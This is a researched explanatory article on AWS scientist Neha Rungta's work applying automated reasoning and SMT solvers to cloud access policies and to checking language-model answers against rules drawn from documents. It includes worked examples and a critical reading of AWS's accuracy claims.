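# Neha Rungta's talks and interviews on automated reasoning for generative AI

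## Who Neha Rungta is and what she means by automated reasoning

Neha Rungta is a computer scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. She works on automated reasoning, in which a computer uses mathematical logic to prove that a system has or lacks a stated property. For most of her career, she applied it to spacecraft, aircraft software and the access rules of cloud accounts. Since December 2024, she has also spoken publicly about generative AI, where AWS applies the same methods to language models' answers and AI agents' actions. Her argument for this relies heavily on what the methods had already achieved in cloud security.

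Rungta did not plan a career in automated reasoning. As an undergraduate at Brigham Young University in Utah, she joined a laboratory that worked on it, partly because she didn't know what it was, she said in Amazon Science's *For Neha Rungta, it's the journey that matters*. She began thinking about graduate study after presenting her work at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. She received her doctorate from Brigham Young in 2009 and became a research scientist at Ames, where she verified unmanned space systems and the conflict detection algorithms used in commercial aircraft, according to the biography printed with her keynote *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!* (2024). SiliconANGLE's *Automated reasoning versus machine learning* (2020) dates her move to Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group to 2017. By the time of her keynote *A billion SMT queries a day* (2022),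 she was director of applied science for AWS Identity, the part of the company that handles access to cloud resources. She held the same post in December 2025, according to MENA TECH's *From reactive to proactive* and Geronimo's *Why enterprise security must anticipate, not chase* (2025).

Much of the public record comes from Amazon or from events that it ran or paid for. AWS sponsored a video interview with her on the streaming programme theCUBE, *Neha Rungta, AWS* (2019). The main exceptions are her talks at academic conferences, starting with *Provable Security at AWS* (2019). The source for one interview, at AWS's re:Invent conference in 2024, is a set of quotations in AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024).

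| Date | Venue | Form | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2019 | Enigma, a USENIX security conference, Burlingame, California | Talk, *Provable Security at AWS* | Abstract, video |
| December 2019 | AWS re:Invent, Las Vegas | Interview with theCUBE | Video, two SiliconANGLE articles |
| Undated, after the launch of IAM Access Analyzer in December 2019 | Amazon Science | Interview | Questions and answers in text |
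| Summer 2022 | AWS re:Inforce, a security conference | Session with Andrew Gacek | Recording |
| August 2022 | Computer-Aided Verification (CAV), Haifa | Keynote, *A billion SMT queries a day* | Condensed text, invited paper |
| 25 October 2024 | SPLASH, a conference on programming and software | Keynote, *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!* | Abstract |
| December 2024 | AWS re:Invent, Las Vegas | Interview with BigDATAwire | Quotations in AIwire |
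| December 2025 | AWS re:Invent | Press roundtable | Edited questions and answers in MENA TECH |
| 17 December 2025 | CXO Insight Middle East | Feature by Geronimo | Article |

In 2025 she also gave a keynote at the International Conference on Software Engineering and a talk at re:Invent. In her talks before December 2024, she discussed the security of cloud accounts and the correctness of AWS's own software, and made no claims about the output of AI models.

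### Rules instead of data

Rungta told theCUBE in 2019 that machine learning and automated reasoning are both branches of AI, "sister fields but on the opposite ends of the spectrum". In machine learning, the computer works out the rules from a great deal of data, while in automated reasoning, people write down rules they already know and algorithms work out what follows from them. A fraud detector trained on past transactions would be an example of machine learning. A program that reads the access rules for a company's files and lists everyone who can open them uses automated reasoning, and it doesn't need a record of who has opened them before.

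Her example at the time was IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS had just announced. IAM (Identity and Access Management) is the AWS system customers use to grant permissions. The tool analyzes a customer's configuration and reports who outside the account has access to what. It does not determine whether that access is a mistake because, as she pointed out, what is good for one business may be bad for another. A customer might learn that John from marketing can read a certain resource, and would then have to decide whether to approve that access.

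In the same interview, Rungta said that with a definitive set of rules there are "no unknowns" (SiliconANGLE, *How automated reasoning is making enterprise operations more secure*, 2019). She is right that the conclusion is certain given the rules, but the rules may not describe the system correctly. Her team's later work on AWS's authorization engine shows how hard it can be to get the rules right.

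Practitioners call the precise statement of what a system must do its specification. They then leave much of the reasoning to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and the theories cover things like whole numbers and strings of text. Rungta recommends that students read a textbook on decision procedures, which she describes as problems that end with a correct answer of yes or no.

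### A worked example

A bucket is a named container for files in Amazon S3, AWS's storage service. Its owner can attach a policy, a list of statements that allow or deny requests. To explain how it checks for public access, AWS uses an example policy in which one statement allows everyone in and another denies any request from outside a single organization. The bucket is therefore not public, but someone skimming the policy might see the word "allow" and conclude that it is.

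To settle the question by logic, let *r* stand for any request at all, and *org(r)* for the organization its sender belongs to, with "none" as a possible value. The allow statement applies to every *r*. The deny statement applies whenever *org(r)* ≠ o-12345678. In AWS a deny always beats an allow, so the bucket accepts *r* when the allow statement applies and the deny statement does not. That boils down to a single condition:

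*org(r)* = o-12345678

AWS infers from the policy that the owner trusts this organization, and checks whether anybody else can get in. "Anybody else" is also a condition:

*org(r)* ≠ o-12345678

The solver now searches for a request that meets both conditions. None can exist, because the same value would have to be both equal and unequal to o-12345678, so the solver reports that the conditions are unsatisfiable. The contradiction holds for any sender, file and time of day, so the result counts as a proof about all requests, even though nobody sent one or listed the possible senders.

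Without the deny statement, the bucket accepts every request, so only the second condition is left, and a sender with no organization satisfies it. The solver can return that anonymous sender as a concrete example of what is wrong with the policy.

A tester who sent a million outside requests and saw them all refused could still only guess about the rest. In her 2022 keynote, Rungta called the stronger kind of result a "universal statement", one that holds over "the entire universe of possibilities" and not just the cases somebody has tested or thought of. Real policies are much longer than this one, with wildcards and many overlapping statements, so a person can rarely spot the contradiction by eye.

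AWS runs such checks with an engine named Zelkova, which turns a policy and a question about it into a query for SMT solvers. It sends the query to several solvers at once and uses the first answer, which can take from a couple of hundred milliseconds to tens of seconds. AWS services supply the questions, so customers do not have to write them. Rungta presented this as the key innovation, because most customers are not logicians and a correct answer to the wrong question is of little use. For example, the S3 Block Public Access setting always checks whether the bucket's policy grants public access.

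### What the Block Public Access guarantee assumes

By late 2024 Rungta was using Block Public Access as her example of what automated reasoning can be used to guarantee. In an interview quoted by AIwire, she said that customers who turn it on are assured that their bucket does not grant unrestricted public access, "not today or any time in the future", even as AWS launches new features and products.

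A proof about today's policy doesn't cover later changes to it. The promise extends to future policies because AWS repeats the check whenever a user tries to attach a policy to a bucket or change an existing one. Before the change goes through, the system calls Zelkova to determine whether the new policy would grant unrestricted public access.

Solvers sometimes run out of time before reaching an answer. Rungta explained in 2022 that when this happens, Block Public Access treats the bucket as public. This is cautious, but it means that a harmless policy the solver cannot settle in time locks out the people who are supposed to use the bucket. Her team met the problem when it wanted to replace the solver CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. On a set of about 15,000 queries, cvc5 solved some that CVC4 could not, but it timed out on others that CVC4 had solved. Switching could therefore have closed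 a customer's bucket even though the customer had changed nothing. The cvc5 developers fixed the discrepancy by restoring a rule that had been disabled, but CVC4 was still twice as fast on many of the easier queries, so AWS kept both.

The guarantee also depends on things outside the solver. The customer has to leave the setting on, which has been the default for new buckets since April 2023. According to AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, turning it off makes an object with a public policy accessible to anyone on the internet who has the link. There are in fact four settings, and AWS recommends all four for each account. Zelkova's logical rules must also match the way AWS evaluates policies, so somebody has to update them when the policy language changes.

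The check also depends on what "public" means. A policy that trusts the wrong organization can pass, since access for one named organization is not unrestricted access. Rungta's sentence is carefully worded on this point, and it begins with the condition that the customer turns the feature on. AWS's product page, *S3 Block Public Access*, describes the feature more broadly, as a way to ensure that objects "never have public access, now and in the future". Rungta has also spoken broadly, equating provable security with "absolute assurance" in the abstract of her 2019 Enigma talk. Her 2022 keynote is the better guide: "The correctness of the answer depends on asking the right question."

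### The verified authorization engine

Zelkova reasons about policies, but a separate program, the authorization engine, applies them to each request to decide whether a person, program or agent may perform a given action. On 25 October 2024, Rungta gave a SPLASH keynote about replacing that engine. She writes in her abstract that the engine evaluates policies trillions of times a day and that AWS replaced it with a formally verified one, meaning an engine with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. She adds that the team ran "over quadrillion tests" because users must not notice the change. According to AWS, her colleagues Lucas Wagner and Sean McLaughlin had presented the same project at re:Inforce earlier that year.

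*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, which Rungta wrote with more than thirty others, including Chakarov and Geldenhuys, explains that the AWS authorization engine protects more than 200 services and answers over a billion calls a second. After about ten years of use, its maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a complex change was safe to deploy. They spent four years on a replacement meant to behave exactly like the original but run faster.

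They started with the specification. No published standard fully described the old engine's behaviour, so they reconstructed it from the engine's code and documentation. They wrote the specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that relies on SMT solvers, and proved 52 properties that they expected to hold. One is the rule from the bucket example, that a deny overrides any allow. Another is that two stars in a row in a wildcard pattern must match the same text as one star.

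Engineers then wrote a fast implementation and proved that it gives the same result as the specification on every input. The specification of the wildcard matcher, for example, is a few lines that a person can read and check, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the length of the text. The production version's running time grows only with the square of the length, but its code is much harder to follow. The proof lets engineers read the simple version and run the fast one. But the 2,751 lines of implementation needed 11,570 lines of specification and proof, and for a time most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days.

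None of this could show that the specification described the old engine correctly. A proof compares the new code with the specification, so it succeeds even if both contain the same mistake. The team therefore also tested the specification early on by feeding generated policies and requests to the old engine and to an executable model of the specification, and found 13 differences. Throughout 2023, they ran the new engine in shadow mode on live traffic and compared its answers with the old engine's, starting with 0.1% of samples and working up to all of them.

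Shadow testing exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification rather than by the proofs or the tools. In one case the team had deliberately dropped milliseconds from dates and times to keep the proofs simple, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread through a global cloud anyway. The old engine kept milliseconds, which occasionally changed the decision. The proof could not have caught this problem because the new code matched the specification.

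The final version agreed with the old engine on all 10<sup>15</sup> samples. At a billion calls a second, that is less than twelve days of traffic, so the samples could still have missed a rare combination of policy and request. For such cases AWS relies on the proof, which covers every input provided that the specification is right, and the tests are the evidence that it is right.

AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024 and kept the old one running as the shadow for another month. After finding no differences, AWS turned the old engine off. The new engine was about three times as fast. The team has since optimized it further and can prove that each optimization leaves the engine's decisions unchanged.

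## Checking a model's answer against written rules

In December 2024, AWS extended this kind of checking from access requests to chatbots' answers. It added a feature called Automated Reasoning checks to Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards in Bedrock, its service for running language models. The feature is meant to catch hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, by comparing a model's answer with logical rules drawn from a customer's own document, such as a staff handbook. Customers do not have to write any logic themselves, because language models translate the text into logic for an SMT solver to check.

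### Turning a document into rules

A customer uploads the document and describes what the chatbot is for, preferably with sample questions and answers. Antje Barth, a developer advocate at AWS, demonstrated the process in the blog post that introduced the preview, *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*. She uploaded a fictional airline's policy on ticket changes, told the system to ignore the policy's ID number, and added a sample question about a misspelled surname. The system breaks the document into small units, translates each into formal logic, and combines the results into a rule set, which AWS calls an Automated Reasoning policy.

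A rule set consists mainly of variables and rules. A variable stands for something the document is about, and its value can be true or false, a number, or one choice from a fixed list, such as the type of leave. Rules connect the variables, usually in the form "if this, then that". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns against leaving out the "if". If a rule set states without conditions that the user is eligible for leave, a question in which the user says they are not eligible contradicts the rules before the solver has considered the answer.

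Each variable also has a description in plain English, which the language models later use to match people's words to the right variable. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in getting the translation right. With a description like "How long the employee has worked", the models may fail to turn "2 years" into 24 months, so AWS advises customers to state the unit and explain the conversion.

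A person then reviews the result. Barth's post explains that the console presents the rules in ordinary language, so a personnel manager can correct them without knowing logic. Since February 2026, reviewers have also been able to compare the rules and variables with the matching content in the original document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). They can test the rules with their own questions and answers or have the system generate test cases. When they are satisfied, they save a version that can't be edited and attach it to the chatbot's guardrail. Later edits go into a draft, so a half-finished change can't affect live answers.

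### A chatbot's answer about leave

Suppose a company grants parental leave only to full-time staff with more than 12 months' service, and that everyone who meets both conditions gets it. The rule set needs two rules:

1. If *full-time* and *months* > 12, then *eligible*.
2. If *eligible*, then *full-time* and *months* > 12.

A full-time employee with 10 months' service asks the chatbot whether she can take parental leave, and it tells her that she qualifies. Language models translate this exchange into premises, the facts that the answer depends on, and claims, the statements that need checking:

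Premises: *full-time* = true, *months* = 10

Claim: *eligible* = true

If the claim is true, the second rule requires *months* to be greater than 12. But the premises set *months* to 10. The rules, the premises and the claim therefore cannot all be true, so the system returns the verdict INVALID and the rule that the claim breaks.

Now suppose she says that she works full-time but doesn't give her length of service. The solver can make the claim true by setting *months* to 18, and false by setting it to 10. The verdict becomes SATISFIABLE, meaning the answer may be right or wrong depending on a fact nobody has stated. The system returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. A developer's program can compare the two to determine that the chatbot should ask how long she has worked there.

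As AWS defines them, the four main verdicts depend on whether the claim can be true and whether it can be false, given the rules and the premises.

| Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict | What the employee tells the chatbot before it says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | VALID | She is full-time and has 18 months' service |
| No | Yes | INVALID | She is full-time and has 10 months' service |
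| Yes | Yes | SATISFIABLE | She is full-time |
| No | No | IMPOSSIBLE | She is full-time and also part-time |

IMPOSSIBLE can also mean that the company's rules contradict one another, in which case the document or its translation is wrong, not the employee.

The example depends on the word "only", which is easy to leave out. AWS's documentation gives the first of the two rules above as an example of a well-formed rule but omits the second. The first rule is enough to confirm that an employee with 18 months' service qualifies. But it doesn't restrict someone with 10 months, because she doesn't meet its condition, so the solver can treat her as either eligible or ineligible. The chatbot's false answer would then come back as SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID. With only the second rule, the system would reject the false answer but could never confirm a true one. A reviewer comparing the first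 rule with the handbook could easily approve it, since everything in it is correct.

### When there is no clear verdict

Three further verdicts cover cases in which the system cannot translate the text reliably or the solver cannot finish.

TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS means the language models' translations of the text differ in meaning. Several models translate it independently, and the developer decides what share of the translations must agree. Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* gives the example of a benefit for people whose contract covers at least 20% of full-time work. An employee says he spends 20% of his time at work, apart from some time off last year to help a relative recover from surgery. He may be describing his contract or how he spends his week. Solvers test whether the competing translations are logically equivalent, and if they aren't, the chatbot can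 ask him which he meant.

TOO_COMPLEX means that the text or the rules exceed what the system can process. According to the Amazon Science article, even rules and a question that fit into 500 bits, about 63 characters of text, allow 2<sup>500</sup> combinations of true and false, more than all the world's computers could check one by one. Solvers can often, but not always, reach an answer without checking every combination. AWS warns customers to avoid exponents and irrational numbers in particular.

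NO_TRANSLATIONS means that some or all of the text does not correspond to any variable. It can appear alongside another verdict. For example, if the chatbot says that the employee qualifies and will receive full pay, but the rule set doesn't cover pay, the system can check only the first claim.

When an answer contains several claims, its overall result is the worst verdict among them. From worst to best, the verdicts are TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE and VALID. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks return findings but do not block answers, so the customer's application has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. In Barth's demonstration, a short program sends the broken rule back to the language model and asks for a new answer. The system can check an answer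 only once it is complete, which adds a delay, and it works only in English.

### Rungta's interview at re:Invent 2024

Rungta spoke to the trade publication BigDATAwire at re:Invent the week of the announcement. The article, which AIwire republished, mixes quotes from her with paraphrase and commentary by the reporter, Alex Woodie. In the sentences he quotes, she talks about the method in general and doesn't mention Automated Reasoning checks by name. The claim that the product was the "first and only" safeguard of its kind came from the company.

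She began by distinguishing two meanings of "model". A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text. The models used in automated reasoning, she said, are "a set of declarative statements about what's true of the system", including what the system assumes and which outputs must follow from given inputs. By that definition, the two leave rules are a very small model.

Rungta named three families of techniques for building and analyzing such models: formal theorem proving, satisfiability solving (as in SMT solvers), and analysis of program code. She described the second as "essentially Boolean logic at the end of it". Automated Reasoning checks belong to that family, as does Zelkova, the engine that tests whether a storage bucket is public.

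Woodie then raised the question of why so few companies use the method if it is so dependable. In his paraphrase, Rungta attributed this to cost, more the cost of developing and testing the rules than the cost of computing. The work requires people who understand automated reasoning and people who understand the subject, so companies had used the method only for systems where a wrong answer could be catastrophic. "How do you know that your rules are right for a complex system?" she asked. She said that this takes a lot of validation, and that it is also hard to know how the rules interact with their environment. "You don't have the rules of the entire world," she said.

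In 2024, Rungta stressed how hard it is to arrive at a definitive set of rules. Five years earlier, she had told theCUBE that such a set leaves "no unknowns".

Mike Miller, AWS's director of product management, was more optimistic about the effort required. In PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI's Hallucinations*, he said that applying automated reasoning once took an "army" of specialists at least a year, and that generative AI had cut this to minutes. That is plausible for producing a first set of rules. It doesn't answer Rungta's question, because an expert in the subject still has to check whether the rules are right, and a missing "only" is no easier to spot when a machine left it out. The work also recurs. The Amazon Science article notes that the US government's daily travel allowances change every year, so any rule set that includes them needs regular updates.

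According to Woodie's paraphrase, Rungta also expected the method to become easier and cheaper to apply as language models get smaller and more specialized. Woodie linked this to Bedrock Model Distillation, a service AWS announced at the same time that trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Woodie does not explain why size should matter. Automated Reasoning checks examine only the text a model produces, so a small model's answer is no easier to check than the same answer from a large one. The argument from specialization is more convincing, because a model that only answers questions about parental leave will make fewer kinds of claim, and a company has a better chance of writing rules for all of them.

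Rungta was enthusiastic about generative AI, which she expected to be "transformative of how we live our lives". Woodie, not Rungta, suggests in the article that some AI agents may one day use automated reasoning to supervise others.

### From "definitively verify" to "up to 99%"

AWS made its strongest promises at the start, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, dated 3 December 2024. The company wrote that its tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy" but use sound mathematics to "definitively verify" that an answer complies with rules created by experts, and it promised "verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, presented the feature on stage. At the time, customers had to request access, and the feature ran only in the Oregon region.

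The general release followed on 6 August 2025, in six American and European regions. This time AWS gave a number, promising "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). This does not mean that the checks catch 99% of false responses, and "up to" makes the figure a best case, not an average. The same announcement still offers "provable assurance" and "mathematically rigorous guarantees".

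Both kinds of wording can be true if they refer to different steps. The solver's conclusion is certain once the rules and the translated text are fixed. But language models do the translation and make mistakes, so the process as a whole can only have a measured accuracy. This was already true in December 2024. Barth's post says the system might fail to recognize the phrase "full-time" if the variable's description mentions only people who work more than 20 hours a week. She called high accuracy the result of "an iterative process". The preview announcement was misleading if readers took "definitively" to cover everything between the employee's question and the verdict. The later figure describes the product more accurately, although AWS weakened it by putting it in the same sentence as "provable assurance".

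The verdicts had also changed. Barth's post used Valid, Invalid and Mixed results, while in April 2025 AWS listed Valid, Invalid and No Data. By August, customers could mark a test answer as valid, invalid or satisfiable. The satisfiable category matters because people who ask about leave often forget to mention a relevant fact, and a system limited to right and wrong would have to misjudge the reply.

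Danilo Poccia, an AWS evangelist, described the other additions in AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). Customers could now save tests and rerun them after each change, generate test scenarios automatically, suggest changes to the rule set in plain language, and adjust how much agreement between translations the system required. They could also process up to 122,880 tokens at once, or about 100 pages. The current documentation gives a much lower limit of 50,000 characters per document, and customers have to split longer documents and merge the resulting rules.

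Poccia's post also quotes Matt Wood of the consultancy PwC, which worked with AWS on a system for managing power cuts. The system uses the checks to test AI-generated responses against established procedures and to rewrite those labelled invalid or satisfiable. Wood called the collaboration "a breakthrough in responsible AI", but the post gives no error rates for the system.

Between the two announcements, several people spoke for the technology, including Miller and Byron Cook, who leads AWS's Automated Reasoning Group and discussed it in April in ITWeb Brainstorm's *The science of being certain* (2025). There is no known statement by Rungta about the general release. She is also not among the speakers listed in AWS's *Elevate your AI security* (2025), a guide to generative AI sessions at that June's re:Inforce conference, where Hart Rossman and Becky Weiss gave the main talk on automated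 reasoning and AI security. The guide covers only a selection of sessions, so she may have spoken at others. She did not write the Amazon Science article that accompanied the August release, since its author mentions a career of more than 30 years in the field and she received her doctorate in 2009. Her next known remarks on AI are from the re:Invent roundtable in December 2025. Neither "definitively verify" nor "up to 99%" should therefore be credited to her.

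### What the rules leave out

Outside experts doubted from the start that the checks would do much about hallucinations in general. Peter van der Putten, who heads the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems and teaches at Leiden University, said in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* that the feature was original and useful for narrow subjects with known rules, but no "silver bullet". He also wondered why a company would not simply give the rules to the language model, though he acknowledged that it might want a separate layer of control. A model given the rules can still misread them, and a separate check may catch the mistake.

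Leonid Feinberg, co-founder of the AI company Verax AI, was more dismissive, telling ITPro that Guardrails AI and Nvidia's NeMo had already made similar moves with limited effect, and that language models are too unpredictable for "such simple tools". His objection is reasonable for questions that clear rules don't cover. It is weaker where a company has such rules, because the solver only has to compare the finished answer with them and doesn't need to predict what the model will write.

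AWS employees have acknowledged that the method does not suit every subject. Miller told PYMNTS that it does not remove all hallucinations and is a poor fit for subjective work, such as a marketing campaign that has to be both empathetic and assertive. Six weeks after the general release, Cook wrote in Fortune (2025) that he would doubt any attempt to define a good poem in logic, and would question a tool that was said to prove that a furnace will never break. He recommended the approach for subjects where people can define what is true, such as eligibility for family leave under US law.

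Even within such a subject, a VALID verdict covers only what the variables capture. AWS's documentation gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the rule set has a variable for having a note but not for whether the note is genuine, the system may find the statement valid. It would probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, and AWS tells developers to treat such a list as a warning. But the ranking that determines the overall result leaves out NO_TRANSLATIONS, so a developer whose program reads only that result could miss the warning.

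Rungta's remark about the rules of the entire world was about complex systems in general, but it also applies here. Somebody has to think of forged notes before a company can add a variable for them, because the solver works only with the variables it has.

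## How one knows that the rules and the translation are right

A VALID verdict from Automated Reasoning checks can still mislead if the rule set misstates what the company meant, or if the language models mistranslate what the employee or the chatbot wrote. The solver can't detect either mistake.

Rungta raised the first problem in her December 2024 interview. Five months later she gave a partial answer, drawn from cloud configuration rather than chatbots.

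### The 2025 keynote

On 1 May 2025, Rungta gave a keynote called *Engineering correctness for a domain* at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Ottawa. The Association for Computing Machinery had a video of it on YouTube by 10 May, according to Lightnews' *#icse2025* (2025), a mirror of social media posts. The abstract is the only known text of the talk, and no known account includes the audience's questions.

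Rungta (2025) begins her abstract with a question that AWS customers often ask, "Have I configured these resources correctly?" Her team designed a small programming language for writing rules that answer it, and found that the language became more powerful the more they restricted it. She writes that developers normally write a specification for a computer to check, with little guidance on whether the specification is accurate. Her team's system instead generates scenarios in which a rule is true or false, and a security engineer decides whether the rule should behave that way.

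The abstract does not name the language, but it is very probably the one that *ControlsDSL* (Alair, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Rungta is one of the paper's 17 authors. A rule in this language, called a control, checks whether the settings of a cloud resource are compliant. Engineers often write controls in Python or Java, where a program can loop or call itself without limit, so a tool may never finish listing everything the program can do.

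ControlsDSL makes proof easier by restricting what a control can contain. It forbids a test from calling itself and has no open-ended loops. A control can go through a list only by applying a named test to each item. Each control therefore has a finite number of paths, each consisting of some conditions and a result, and a tool can list them all. The language also limits the conditions to kinds that an SMT solver can decide.

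One control requires that a firewall not accept traffic from every address on the internet. The system generates two main scenarios for it, one in which every inbound rule is safe and the firewall is compliant, and one in which some inbound rule is unsafe and the firewall is non-compliant. Further scenarios define "safe", so an engineer can review the control without reading code. Alair and colleagues prove that every well-formed input matches exactly one scenario, and that the scenario correctly predicts the result.

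They tested the language on 397 controls that AWS runs in production. The typical control had five or six main scenarios, though the most complex had 179. The solver can remove scenarios that contradict themselves. In the 86 controls converted from Python or Java, it found that 142 of 1,279 main scenarios could never happen, and a person would otherwise have had to dismiss each of those by hand.

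### A wrong limit in the leave rule

The same method can expose a mistake in the parental leave rule. Suppose the rule set says 12 months or more, instead of more than 12. A generated case might then read:

*full-time* = true, *months* = 12, *eligible* = true

A personnel manager who knows the policy will see that this employee doesn't qualify yet, without having to spot a ≥ that should be a > in a long list of rules.

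The case reveals the error only if the generator picks 12 months. A case with 30 months' service follows the same path through the rule and gives the correct result under both versions, so one example per path could miss the error. ControlsDSL reduces this risk because its scenarios display the conditions, so a reviewer could see "*months* ≥ 12" next to the result.

ControlsDSL can also compare two versions of a control. Given both versions of the leave rule, a solver would look for a length of service that meets one limit and not the other:

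*months* ≥ 12 and not (*months* > 12)

In whole months, the only solution is 12. But this comparison requires a correct version, and a company that has just translated its handbook for the first time doesn't have one. AWS had older versions when it converted its Python and Java controls. One of them relied on the unstated assumption that a list never contained duplicates. The solver produced a list with duplicates as a counterexample, and the engineers then wrote the assumption down.

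### Generated tests in Automated Reasoning checks

The August 2025 release of Automated Reasoning checks included a similar step. The system generates a scenario from the rule set, and the reviewer marks whether it can happen. If it can't, the reviewer can add a note to help correct the rules. AWS recommends that anyone who isn't an expert in logic test a new rule set this way first. In November, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced that the system also writes test questions and answers based on the customer's document.

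The two kinds of test catch different mistakes. A scenario comes from the rules, so it can show that they allow something they shouldn't. It doesn't depend on translation, so if the reviewer disagrees with it, the rules must be wrong. A test question comes from the document and goes through the same translation as a live answer, so a failure could come from either the rules or the translation. But a test question can also touch on a subject that the rules leave out.

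The August feature closely resembles what Rungta described in May, but no known source credits her with designing it. The main research paper on the checks, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 authors, and she isn't one of them. She is also not among the 30 listed on a later version with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues. Niloofar Razavi of AWS co-wrote both this paper and the one on ControlsDSL, so the two groups overlap, but that doesn't show where the idea came from.

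### What a reviewer can miss

Suppose the handbook also excludes staff on fixed-term contracts, and the system drops that sentence when it builds the rule set. No variable stands for the type of contract, so the generated scenarios cover only working hours and length of service. The manager sees a full-time employee with 18 months' service who is eligible, and approves the case because it looks right. Likewise, the completeness proof for ControlsDSL covers every path through a control but not a requirement the control's author forgot. A test question about fixed-term contracts could reveal the gap, but AWS does not promise a question for every sentence in the document.

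A reviewer can also approve a case that is plainly wrong. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Benjamin Livshits (2026) of Imperial College London argues that the person in such a process becomes its weakest link, and gives Automated Reasoning checks as one of two examples. He is mainly concerned with programmers who accept whatever code an AI system suggests. A manager reviewing a leave policy has more time and more reason to be careful, but there is little evidence about how careful reviewers are. Alair and colleagues counted scenarios and lines of code but did not run a user study.

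In a small case study, An and colleagues compared an automatically generated rule set for Ryanair's refund policy with one that people had corrected. The automatic set wrongly approved 2 of 62 test answers, while the corrected set wrongly approved none. The corrected set also confirmed 20 of the 44 correct answers, up from 11. The corrections took several person-hours. Only about a third of the tests were held back while the corrections were made, so the results may make the corrected set look better than it is.

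Some of the problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who travelled anyway can claim it. Logic can't settle that, so someone who knows what the airline intended has to decide.

Translating the document introduced other problems. The policy first states that anyone who misses a flight that operated gets no refund, and later lists exceptions, such as for passengers who were denied boarding. The system encoded the general rule without the exceptions. It therefore returned IMPOSSIBLE for a question about denied boarding and listed the two conflicting rules, so the reviewers knew where to look.

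### Agreement between translations

Even with correct rules, the checks can give a wrong result if the language models mistranslate the conversation, so the system compares three models' translations of each exchange. A claim's confidence score is the share of translations that support the same link between the premises and the claim. By default, all three must support the same link, or the system returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS.

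Suppose an employee writes that she has worked full-time for "just over a year", and the chatbot tells her that she qualifies for leave. Two of three models translate her service as *months* > 12, and the third as *months* = 12. The first translation scores 2/3 and would make the answer VALID, while the second scores 1/3 and would make it INVALID. Neither score reaches the threshold, so the system doesn't choose between them.

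Agreement is useful evidence, but models can make the same mistake. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, a paper with three AWS authors, studied when to trust agreement. They had a language model translate each text ten times and grouped the logically equivalent translations. When one group dominated, it was likely to contain the correct translation. When the translations were more evenly spread, the correct one could be in the second-largest group, or the largest group was no longer reliable.

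A small model trained on the selected translations matched the reference translation at the first attempt on 44% of test items, up from 16%. It still failed on 45% of them after ten attempts. AWS's product may well use stronger models, but the result shows that the task is still hard for a small one.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS did not explain in its announcements how it calculated the "up to 99%" figure. The closest published figure is the soundness that Bayless and colleagues reported in November 2025, which was above 99%. An and colleagues define it as follows:

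soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

A wrong approval is a VALID verdict on an answer that isn't valid. The measure counts every refusal to approve as harmless, even when the answer was correct, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. The authors acknowledge that this rewards abstention and therefore also report recall, the share of valid answers that the system confirms.

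Their test began with ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents with answers written by people. They used 391 questions and answers on 59 documents, then made faulty versions by removing a necessary condition, reversing the answer or combining contradictory conditions. This gave them 377 valid examples and 186 that were not valid. They ran each example three times, for 1,689 decisions, using automatically generated rule sets that nobody had corrected.

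| Method | Wrong approvals, of 558 | Valid answers confirmed, of 1,131 | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three of three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, two of three agree | 14 | 191 | 99.2% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| LINC, an earlier research system that also uses logic | 1 | 75 | 99.9% |

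In the strictest setting, the checks confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, a recall of 14.9%. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. If AWS's phrase "accuracy at detecting correct responses" refers to this kind of result, it is badly chosen, because most readers would take it to mean that the checks recognize nearly all correct answers.

Of the system's 179 VALID verdicts, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18, so 99.4% soundness does not mean that a VALID verdict is right 99.4% of the time. The three language-model judges were wrong in about one approval in 13. The system made a third as many wrong approvals as the judges, but largely because it approved far fewer answers.

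Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the test answers were not valid, and the checks approved 1.8% of those. If none of the answers had been valid and the checks had still approved 1.8% of them, soundness would have been 98.2%.

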